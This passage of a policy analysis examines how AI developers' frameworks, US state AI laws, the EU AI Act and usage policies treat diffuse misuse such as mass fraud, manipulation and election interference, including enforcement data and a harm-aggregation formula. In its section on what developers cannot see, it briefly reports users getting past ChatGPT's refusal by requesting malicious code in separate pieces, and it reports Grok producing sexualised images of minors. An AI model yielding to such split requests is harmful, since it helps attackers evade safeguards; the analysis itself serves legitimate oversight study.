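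OpenAI also considers how quickly harm occurs, but version 2 of its Preparedness Framework excludes slow harms that people can remedy from tracking. Google DeepMind tracks the ability and considers the slowness of the harm when deciding how much security to recommend. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because slow harm gives people time to respond only if somebody notices it, and tests can give an early warning. Slowness is less reassuring if someone steals the model, because the developer can no longer monitor its use.

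### Harmful manipulation in OpenAI's 2026 framework

A form of persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework. The European Union's Code of Practice, one of the rules behind that document, requires developers to consider harmful manipulation.

OpenAI defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Unlike Google DeepMind's definition, this one does not require people to interact with the model, so a network of fake news sites could count. Scams are not among the examples, although a broad reading of "distortion" might include them.

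OpenAI says much less about how it would measure harmful manipulation than it does about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For those three risks, it describes three tiers of ability, with examples of what a model can do at each. For manipulation, it gives only a short paragraph, calling the approach exploratory and saying that the tier may change substantially. Before release, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but it is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

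OpenAI's stated reason is that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. This is plausible for influence operations, because their success depends on who runs them, where they publish and whether anyone believes them. Testing the model reveals little about these factors. Monitoring can reveal many accounts producing the same political message under different names.

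But monitoring finds people who are already misusing a model, while testing can show, before they get access, that a new model is much more manipulative than the last one. OpenAI uses both to guard against cyberattacks. It could do the same for manipulation without setting a strict threshold, for example by running a study like Google DeepMind's on each major model and publishing the results.

The new category has some practical effect. OpenAI must assess its framework at least once a year, and the framework's general rule against releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable also covers manipulation. But the rule is hard to apply to manipulation because the framework describes no tiers for it, whereas it describes three for cyberattacks. OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, where it can use those tiers to report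 a model's ability in cyberattacks but not in manipulation.

OpenAI has restored manipulation as a recognised risk but still handles it mainly through trust and safety. Google DeepMind's capability level for manipulation is closer to how frameworks usually treat a risk, because it combines a described ability with tests and a condition for release, although the words "substantially" and "severe" in its definition leave the company wide discretion. If a new model proved far more manipulative than its predecessors, Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it had reached that level, whereas OpenAI has not said how manipulative a model must be to require stronger safeguards.

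## How laws define catastrophic and systemic risk

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal duties, so how legislators define serious risk affects what developers must plan for. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single event to cause all the damage. The European Union's AI Act instead regulates systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition sets no numerical threshold and does not require a single incident, so it may cover a year of small frauds that the states' definition excludes.

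### California's definition, phrase by phrase

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers only "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore does not cover scams run on smaller models, however much money they bring in.

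The definition in the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". It covers dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, so a developer cannot wait for the first disaster before acting. Legislators did not define "foreseeable" or "material". AI-assisted fraud is certainly foreseeable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed cloned voices in financial scams among the malicious uses of advanced models in its September 2025 analysis.

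The developer's model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. A chatbot that carries on a romance scam for three months clearly contributes to the victim's loss, while one that corrects the spelling in a single message probably does not. A year of AI-assisted fraud would include both kinds of case and many in between, so anyone adding up the losses would have to decide which to count.

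The harm must then exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property losses. "Serious injury" is not explained in the definitions, so it is unclear whether severe psychological harm is enough. Property can be tangible or intangible, so money stolen from a bank account should count, as a wrecked machine does. But legislators excluded falls in the value of equity, so if a fake news report cut a bank's market value by $5 billion, the shareholders' losses would not count.

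The words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the reference to property, so a lawyer could argue that they limit only the property losses and that deaths from separate events can be added together. The Committee read them more broadly. After listing both amounts, it wrote that "such harm must arise from a single incident".

The incident must also involve conduct on the law's list, such as theft or extortion by an AI acting without human supervision. Election disinformation, fake news sites and sexualised images of colleagues are not on the list. An AI agent that blackmailed people with such images might be committing extortion, but the harm to each victim would still have to be part of one incident.

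Legislators also excluded three sources of risk:

- information from a model that people can find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model
- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute

A developer could rely on the first exclusion if its model wrote a scam script that anyone can copy from a website. Showing that a rival's chatbot writes the same script would not be enough, because the script must be available from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also covers only information, and a long conversation with a particular victim is more than information.

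### What developers must do about such a risk

California's definition determines what a large developer's safety framework must cover and affects what the developer must report. The law requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and harm from a catastrophic risk is one kind of critical safety incident. A developer that discovered all 400,000 frauds in the earlier example would not have to report them as that kind of incident.

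Other kinds of critical safety incident have no such minimum. A developer has to report losing control of a frontier model, or the theft of a model's parameters, if even one person is injured as a result. Legislators were therefore willing to collect reports of small harms that might be early signs of a larger danger, but they did not extend this to people misusing a model that is working as its developer intended.

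### How the wording changed in 2025

An earlier draft came much closer to covering mass fraud. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the draft's definitions in an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025.

| Part of the definition | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | "more than 100 people" | "more than 50 people" |
| Events that count together | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "a single incident" |
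| Theft and extortion by a model | "with limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Cyberattacks | The model could "conduct or assist in" one | Only attacks with no meaningful human oversight |

Suppose one gang committed 350,000 of the frauds and took $1.05 billion. Under the July draft, the state could have treated the gang's operation as one scheme. If chatbots talked to the victims and the gang only collected the money, the phrase "limited human intervention" might also have applied. Under the enacted law, the developer could argue that the gang supervised the chatbots, that each fraud was a separate incident, and that legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

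That last argument is strong but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes delete words because they think them redundant, and "incident" has no fixed length in ordinary English. People call an oil spill that lasts for weeks one incident. But even a single gang's frauds are harder to describe that way, because the gang has to deceive each victim separately, whereas an oil spill has one source.

The Committee's September analysis says that amendments "to address opposition concerns" had narrowed and refined various definitions, but it doesn't explain why they removed schemes and courses of conduct or lowered the number of people from 100 to 50. The lower number made the law broader, while most of the other amendments made it narrower. It makes little difference to diffuse misuse, where each act usually harms one person.

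The opponents' remaining complaints were not about which harms should count together either. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the focus on large developers, the treatment of companies that modify models, the disclosure of sensitive information, the rules for whistleblowers and the penalties.

A working group convened by Newsom had advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The Committee justified its list of dangerous conduct by arguing that each item had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed.

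This reasoning fits biological weapons and sophisticated hacking but fits fraud badly, because people without any expertise have always been able to lie for money. Frontier models mainly let one fraudster deceive more people at lower cost. If marginal risk includes a large increase in an old crime, the working group's principle supports counting frauds together.

The Committee described a secret experiment in which researchers used chatbots posing as people to change Reddit users' opinions, and warned that such exploitation at scale could "undermine democratic institutions." It did not explain why the definition omitted manipulation.

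The single-incident threshold has a practical argument in its favor, although the Committee did not make it. A developer can usually tell when one attack has caused enormous damage, so a 15-day deadline makes sense in that case, but it does not know the running total of all the frauds its customers commit. Banks and police forces would have to supply those figures, often months later, and most of them could not say which model the fraudster had used.

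### The vetoed SB 1047

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm from models so advanced that none were yet known to exist. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train.

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and set the financial threshold at $500 million, half of SB 53's. For attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, it covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so related attacks could count together.

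Another part of the definition covered crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. It required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but the damage did not have to come from one incident. The $1.2 billion in frauds is more than twice that sum. If all the swindlers used the same model, a prosecutor could have argued that the model's conduct caused the whole loss. The argument would have failed for any swindler who closely directed the chatbot, and a court might also have refused to treat separate customers' crimes as one model's conduct.

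SB 1047 therefore left more room for counting aggregate harm than SB 53 does, though it was written with weapons, infrastructure and autonomous crime in mind. Newsom vetoed it for reasons unrelated to counting incidents. In his veto message, which the Committee reprinted in 2025, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

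His point about size applies especially to fraud, because a scammer does not need the most capable model to flatter a lonely person or imitate a bank's customer service. SB 53 still kept a computing threshold and added one for revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, did not require "critical harm" to come from a single incident. It defined the term as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. If an AI agent had committed all 400,000 frauds unsupervised, the state could have argued that the full $1.2 billion counted toward the threshold.

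Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's RAISE Act with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused to replace it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept several of New York's provisions but took much of its text from California. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026).

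The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same amounts and list of conduct as California's, and it includes the words "arising from a single incident". New York thus took the single-incident threshold from California along with the rest of the definition, so any reason for the threshold would have to come from California.

New York's law leaves more room for later changes than California's. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may adopt rules to implement it. Such a rule could perhaps clarify what an incident is, but it could not remove the word "single". From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with any changes to the law it recommends. California's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations about the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but its task does not include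 the definition of catastrophic risk.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the governor signed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Like those definitions, the one in the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a single incident. The version that passed the state Senate also excluded falls in the value of equity, as the other two states do.

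Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework. From then on, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Capitol News Illinois (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the country. The audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant even if its framework did not mention fraud.

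At the signing, Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. He said governments had responded to each by building safeguards so that people could trust the technology. Car safety is an awkward comparison for a law with a single-incident threshold, because most road deaths happen in crashes that kill one or two people, and governments regulate cars largely because of the yearly total.

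### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets three conditions for systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

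This definition does not require a single incident or set a minimum number of deaths or financial loss. Under it, reach is also a source of risk in its own right. A model with 300 million users can do a great deal of damage through small harms, even if it is no more dangerous to any one person than a model with 3,000 users.

Reach also affects which models the law covers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the American figure. Newsom's working group noted, in a passage the California committee quoted, that European regulators can also consider other criteria, including the number of registered users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users counts as having a high impact on the market because of its reach.

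The first part of the European definition is the main obstacle to treating mass fraud as a systemic risk. If fraudsters do equally well with an older or smaller model, the risk may not be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A regulator would need evidence that the most advanced models make fraud substantially more successful or allow many more people to commit it. This resembles the question of uplift in company frameworks, but here the uplift can come from volume as well as skill.

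The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code describes harmful manipulation as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Covert election campaigns are the most obvious case.

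Romance scams use all the same methods, but they may not target a "large population." A single group that scams 400,000 people probably does. If 400,000 unconnected swindlers each deceive one stranger, none of them is targeting a population, even though they all get the same help from the model. A regulator could still consider the combined effect, because the Code is concerned with what a model enables. A developer could reply that "strategic" implies a common plan.

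The Code also requires developers to look beyond the four named risks for others that could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its examples include threats to economic security and democratic processes, and intimate images made without consent. Mass fraud could qualify as a threat to economic security even if it is not harmful manipulation. The example of intimate images covers a kind of diffuse misuse that the American definitions leave out.

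To decide whether a risk is systemic, developers consider several characteristics, including how much it depends on reach, how fast it develops, whether people can reverse it, and whether it can compound or cascade. Harms compound when they make one another worse, which the losses of separate fraud victims do not necessarily do. They would compound if victims and their friends stopped answering calls from their banks, because the banks could then no longer warn them about the next fraud. Evidence of this would give a developer a better reason to call mass fraud systemic than the size of the losses alone.

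The EU AI Act gives less weight to aggregate harm in its rules on reporting incidents. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the effects of each one, such as a death or serious harm to property. A loss of $3,000 might be serious harm to the property of a poor household. But no provision requires a developer to report a large number of minor incidents because of their combined harm.

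### The $1.2 billion fraud example

The table applies each text to the 400,000 frauds of $3,000, assuming that the model is large enough for the law to cover it.

| Text | Can separate events count together? | Would the frauds qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes for a series of attacks on infrastructure; no single-incident threshold for crimes by a model | Possibly, if the model acted with limited human oversight |
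| California SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct | Not if the swindlers were unconnected; possibly if one largely automated scheme took over $1 billion |
| California SB 53, as enacted | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Nothing forbids it, and there is no minimum sum | Possibly, if the danger is specific to the most advanced models and affects society at scale |

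Under the broader European definition, a developer may have to assess the risk of fraud, keep it at an acceptable level and be able to justify its judgement to the European Commission's AI Office, but the definition does not require it to prevent the frauds. In the three American states, a developer can leave fraud out of its framework and still comply.

### What courts and regulators have not decided

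No court appears to have interpreted "single incident" in SB 53, and none can yet have applied the New York or Illinois laws. The meaning of "single incident" will matter most for campaigns that one AI agent runs. Courts have also not said how much supervision is "meaningful". A fraudster who reads every message supervises the model, but checking a bank balance once a week may not be enough.

It is also unsettled whether a state could enforce promises that go beyond the statutory definition. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million if it does not. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. If OpenAI broke a commitment on harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, it could argue that the commitment was never part of the framework as the law defines it. California could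 answer that the company had published one document and had to follow all of it.

The EU's AI Office has not publicly decided whether mass fraud counts as harmful manipulation, a separate systemic risk or neither. Developers make the first judgement when they identify the risks of a new model.

California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027. These summaries may be the first official indication of how developers understand the word "incident". But the office will mostly see events that developers thought they had to report, and a developer that treats every fraud as a separate event will not have reported any.

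## What usage policies require and how they are enforced

Developers that leave fraud out of their safety frameworks still forbid it in their usage policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, maker of the Grok chatbot) all ban scams and deceptive impersonation. Their policies differ more on disinformation and political campaigning, and the companies publish little that would let an outsider judge how well they enforce the rules.

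### What the policies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, eight days after Anthropic's revised policy. SpaceXSI's current rules (2026) took effect in August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that version simplified the language but did not change the rules or how they are enforced.

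| Developer | Fraud and impersonation | False information | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans scams, phishing, forged documents and fake personas meant to mislead | Bans misleading information about people, groups, events or laws, and false health or science claims | Bans false claims about candidates or voting, fake statements from officials, and deceptive efforts to lower turnout |
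| OpenAI | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | No separate rule, though the ban on deceit may apply | Bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage voting |
| Google | Bans scams and impersonation intended to deceive | Bans deceptive claims about harmful health practices and about who made the content | Bans deceptive claims about governmental or democratic processes |
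| SpaceXSI | Bans scams, deceptive impersonation and fake accounts | No rule that names disinformation | No rule that names elections |

SpaceXSI bans "materially misrepresenting" evidence, endorsements "or other information", which is broad enough to cover a false polling date, but users and the people who enforce the rule have to infer this. The earlier version, xAI (2025), was even shorter. It banned scams and spam but did not mention fake accounts or altering a photograph to undress someone, both of which SpaceXSI now forbids.

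Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's October 2026 revision gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section, which the company said applied to both political and commercial deception. The section covers hiding who paid for a political message, posting fake reviews, and planting misleading pages for search engines and AI systems to draw on. Teknófilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026) notes that the company had already banned fake accounts and fabricated news outlets, but in rules scattered across several sections.

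Anthropic also forbids customers to build or sell tools for such campaigns. This matters for diffuse misuse because someone who sells software for running fake accounts can supply hundreds of people who post false claims, even if they never post any themselves. The company's guidance on AI agents also prohibits using them to automate influence operations or to manage multiple accounts to evade detection.

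### Political campaigning

The companies disagree most about honest political persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the banned activity as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech for the candidate, but not to write 50,000 emails tailored to individual voters, even if every word is true and a staff member checks each email. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* keeps this ban and the company's ban on political advertisements on its platform.

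Anthropic has removed its blanket ban on personalised voter and campaign targeting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. A campaign can now use Claude to prepare voter information in different languages, for example, but Anthropic still forbids deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data. It would therefore probably accept the 50,000 honest emails.

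OpenAI's rule is unusual because a campaign can break it through quantity alone. OpenAI says its limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, which implies that even truthful messages might do harm in bulk. The limits also deny a useful tool to small campaigns that can't afford writers. Anthropic's approach lets those campaigns use the tool, but it requires the company to recognise deception, which may not be visible in any single message.

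### Enforcement from refusal to ban

OpenAI used to check many customers' products in advance. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it clarified in February 2021 that tools for generating tweets were not allowed, and by 2022 it was reviewing applications. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automatic and manual monitoring, so enforcement now mostly starts when someone types a request.

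The first obstacle to misuse is the model itself, which may refuse if a swindler asks for help deceiving lonely people on a dating site. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company trains Claude with human feedback and a written set of principles, called a constitution. This training aims to help Claude recognise a harmful request even if the user disguises it as role-play.

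Anthropic tested how its models handle election-related requests by giving them 300 harmful ones, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, or about one mistake in 600. Including legitimate requests is a good design because a model that refused everything would fail half the test. But Anthropic wrote and ran the test itself, and a high score on recognisable requests is weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone who never states what the text is for.

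If the model answers, classifiers may still detect the misuse. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers and can run several at once, each set up to detect one kind of harm. A classifier might detect a request for money in a romantic message. It has less evidence of fraud if the scammer asks only for a friendly reply to a stranger's message about her day.

That message may look suspicious only when compared with others. If twenty accounts ask for replies in the voice of the same widowed engineer, the repetition suggests a misuse campaign. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore includes monitoring for patterns across many users. Anthropic forbids customers from coordinating malicious activity across accounts, so it can act against the group as well as individual messages. Searching for such patterns means processing many innocent conversations, and OpenAI says it monitors with privacy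 safeguards and clear review processes.

People then investigate. Anthropic has a threat-intelligence team for coordinated abuse, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Investigators can compare what an account generated with what appeared on a website or social network. They need that outside evidence because, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), offenders typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social-media accounts.

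Penalties differ between companies. Anthropic may act on suspicion alone, while Google notifies the user of a confirmed violation and may restrict access after repeated ones. Google can also restrict the person's whole Google account, which may be a stronger deterrent than losing access to a chatbot. The three largest developers all allow appeals.

A scammer banned by an AI company still has his victims' addresses, so the company may need to share information with others. OpenAI shares findings with partners "where appropriate", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That wording leaves the decision to OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they’re suspected of malicious activities* names Meta as one recipient. Sharing with Meta makes sense when a scam begins in a chatbot and continues on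 a social network.

AI companies' contact with the police is easier to count for child abuse than for fraud. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. It also lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, but does not show how many concerned fraud. Anthropic promises in its usage policy to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but makes no such promise in its rules on scams.

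### Threat reports

A threat report is a developer's public account of misuse it found and stopped. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company began publishing these reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025, or about two a month. The cases range from state surveillance to the scam networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). Anthropic published its first report in 2025.

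Other companies can use these reports to look for the same methods, and the developer may change its own rules in response. According to Teknófilo, the misuse Anthropic described in its September 2026 report helped shape the policy revision announced the following month.

They are much less useful for measuring the problem, and so are the figures that developers choose to publish. For example, OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The estimate relies on OpenAI's internal signals, so it leaves out any scam the company failed to notice. The ratio also doesn't measure harm, because one swindler's conversation may produce a script for a thousand victims, far more people than are protected when someone checks a suspicious text.

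### What the numbers of bans show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than sixteen times the 690,000 it reported for the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Before that increase, bans had fallen from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025, earlier edition).

Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions as well as its usage policy, and it gives no breakdown, so the sixteenfold rise in bans does not show a sixteenfold rise in scams. A person who signs up from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful. The two editions from 2025 mention only the usage policy as grounds for enforcement, so the company may also have widened what it counts. More users, better detection or a few operators opening accounts in bulk could each explain part of the increase.

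Anthropic also doesn't publish the totals needed to interpret this figure. The number of active accounts would show how common bans are, and the number of abusive accounts, including those nobody caught, would show how well enforcement works. If there were 12 million abusive accounts, Anthropic stopped nearly all of them, but if there were 100 million, it missed most. No company can know the number of abusive accounts exactly, but it could estimate it by having staff review a random sample of conversations.

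Appeals offer a partial check on wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 for every 100 appeals. In the second half of 2024, users filed 36,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4 for every 100. Either a larger share of contested bans are mistakes, or the company has become more willing to reverse them. Neither figure is the error rate for all bans, because most people who lose an account never appeal.

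Some accounts also matter far more than others. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media. Those four would be a negligible share of a total of 11.4 million, yet each might have reached more people than thousands of spam accounts.

OpenAI's transparency page gives no comparable total of banned accounts. The company publishes moderation data for the European Union by type of violation, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these figures count actions, and that one piece of content can lead to several. OpenAI also records a warning as a suspension, and the letter cautions that the data may not be comparable with other services'. The EU data show that a breakdown by harm is feasible, but readers cannot reliably compare OpenAI's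 figures with Anthropic's.

### Independent tests

Outsiders have published few tests of how companies enforce these rules. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Grok in its mobile app, on its website and through its account on the social network X. It rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and found "failing content moderation". The review was about young users' safety, so it provides little evidence about fraud or election interference.

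In a cruder test that same month, Grok responded to ordinary users' prompts by producing sexualised images of minors on X, in apparent violation of xAI's own policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). A clear prohibition does not prevent misuse if the model complies with the request and no filter blocks the output.

The policies themselves discourage more systematic research. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, but the same policy permits model evaluation and benchmarking, so a researcher cannot be sure which studies are allowed. Anthropic bans unauthorised attempts to make its models produce harmful outputs, and SpaceXSI requires official consent. Google may make exceptions for scientific work. Companies have a reason for these rules, since any attacker could claim to be a researcher, but the rules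 also let companies decide who checks them.

Even a permitted study would mostly measure how often the model refuses requests. To test whether a company notices a long scam spread over many accounts, researchers would have to simulate such a scam, preferably with volunteers as victims and without telling the enforcement staff. The company could run this test with outsiders and publish how long it took to detect the scam.

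### Compared with a safety framework

The table compares the steps that developers or laws require for catastrophic risks with those that apply to fraud, disinformation and election interference. No company's framework includes every item in the middle column.

| Step | Catastrophic risks | Diffuse misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Developers test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons | Google DeepMind tests manipulation and Anthropic tests election requests; no framework requires a fraud test |
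| Threshold that can stop release | OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity requires sufficient safeguards first | Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for manipulation; no developer has one for fraud |
| Report on safeguards | Google DeepMind prepares safety cases and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports | Threat reports describe selected cases but do not assess whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Outside review | Anthropic has added outside review of Risk Reports; Illinois will require audits from 2028 | The usage policies provide for none |
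| Decision by senior leaders | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards | Staff decide on accounts; the usage policies describe no decision about releasing a model |
| Public disclosure | Risk Reports and system cards | Threat reports, some ban totals and moderation data for the European Union |

Frameworks cover harmful manipulation, which includes covert election campaigns, more than any other diffuse harm, and they cover fraud the least. The underlying difference between the two instruments is that a framework sets out what the developer will do before it releases a model, while a usage policy mainly sets out what customers must not do and provides that the developer "may" act if they disobey. If a company's staff missed all 400,000 frauds in the earlier example, the fraudsters would have broken its usage policy, but the company would not have.

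Developers also keep the right to make exceptions. OpenAI can exempt specific partners from certain restrictions, and Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. This flexibility can serve good purposes, but it makes a usage policy a weak basis for holding the developer accountable.

Trust-and-safety work has one advantage over testing before release, which is that it deals with real offenders, who may use a model in ways no tester imagined. For example, investigating scammers' accounts could reveal that they mainly wanted help with translation, which a laboratory test of persuasion would not show.

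### What a developer cannot see

Monitoring works best when one person does everything in one account, but many offenders do not work that way. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other models.

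That case also involved more than one provider, which OpenAI said it was seeing more often. In 2026 OpenAI again reported that offenders may use different AI models at different stages. One company may see only a translation and another only a portrait. Companies can connect the pieces by sharing information, but someone has to suspect one piece before asking about the rest.

Some harmful requests look innocent even when they all come from one account. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes Russian-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for help with separate pieces of code after it blocked direct requests for malicious software. Fraud may be even harder to detect because it mostly involves ordinary writing. Refusing to translate affectionate messages, for example, would stop some romance scams but affect far more couples than criminals. The purpose behind the requests is better evidence,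 but it may become clear only after weeks.

Resellers stand between the developer and the offender. If a business buys access and passes it on to thousands of people, the developer may see a single customer making very varied requests. Banning that customer also cuts off the honest users, and it doesn't give the developer access to the reseller's records. Anthropic applies its policy to people who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and bans unauthorised resale. OpenAI now requires services that give others direct access to its models to obtain approval first. This brings back advance checks for one group of customers, four years after OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. The rule will help less with companies that hide what they are doing than with those that apply.

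The developer of an open-weight model may see none of its use, because someone who downloads the parameters and runs them on their own computer sends the developer no requests and has no account to close. That person can also remove filters that run outside the model and retrain the model to refuse less. The developer can still put a usage policy in the licence and take a known violator to court, but it must learn of the violation from others, such as a victim or the police.

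The limit depends more on where the model runs than on the model itself. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor and ban them much as OpenAI does. But its rules may be looser, and a customer it bans can still download the same model. A developer worried about misuse therefore has to rely mainly on tests and training before it releases the parameters.

Switching to another model after a ban might take little effort. In an early case, during Dean Phillips's run for the 2024 Democratic presidential nomination, OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi for making a chatbot that imitated him. The political group behind the bot reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. OpenAI's ban could not stop the group from building the same bot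 elsewhere.

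## Theory: when many small harms add up to a large one

No developer can see all the misuse of AI, because offenders move from one model to another. But the total harm over a stated period equals the number of attempts times the success rate times the average loss per success.

The 400,000 frauds in the earlier example might come from 80 million attempts, of which 0.5 per cent succeed and cost the victim $3,000 each: 80,000,000 × 0.005 × $3,000 = $1.2 billion. Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the total if the other two stay the same. They often don't, because a swindler who contacts twice as many people soon runs out of the most likely victims.

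AI causes only the harm that would not have happened without it. If the same swindlers would have made 30 million attempts by hand, with the same success rate and takings per victim, they would have stolen $450 million anyway, and AI caused the other $750 million. Nobody can observe the same year without AI, so the harm it caused can only be estimated.

The formula works best for theft, where the losses can be added up in money. It leaves out people whom an attack reaches but does not fool. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) suggests that for mass attacks such as spam, the harm to these people may be many times what the attackers take from their victims. In the fraud example, this harm would be modest. If each of the 79.6 million failed attempts wasted a minute, the lost time would total about 1.3 million hours, worth about $27 million at $20 an hour.

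### Why cheaper attempts widen the pool of targets

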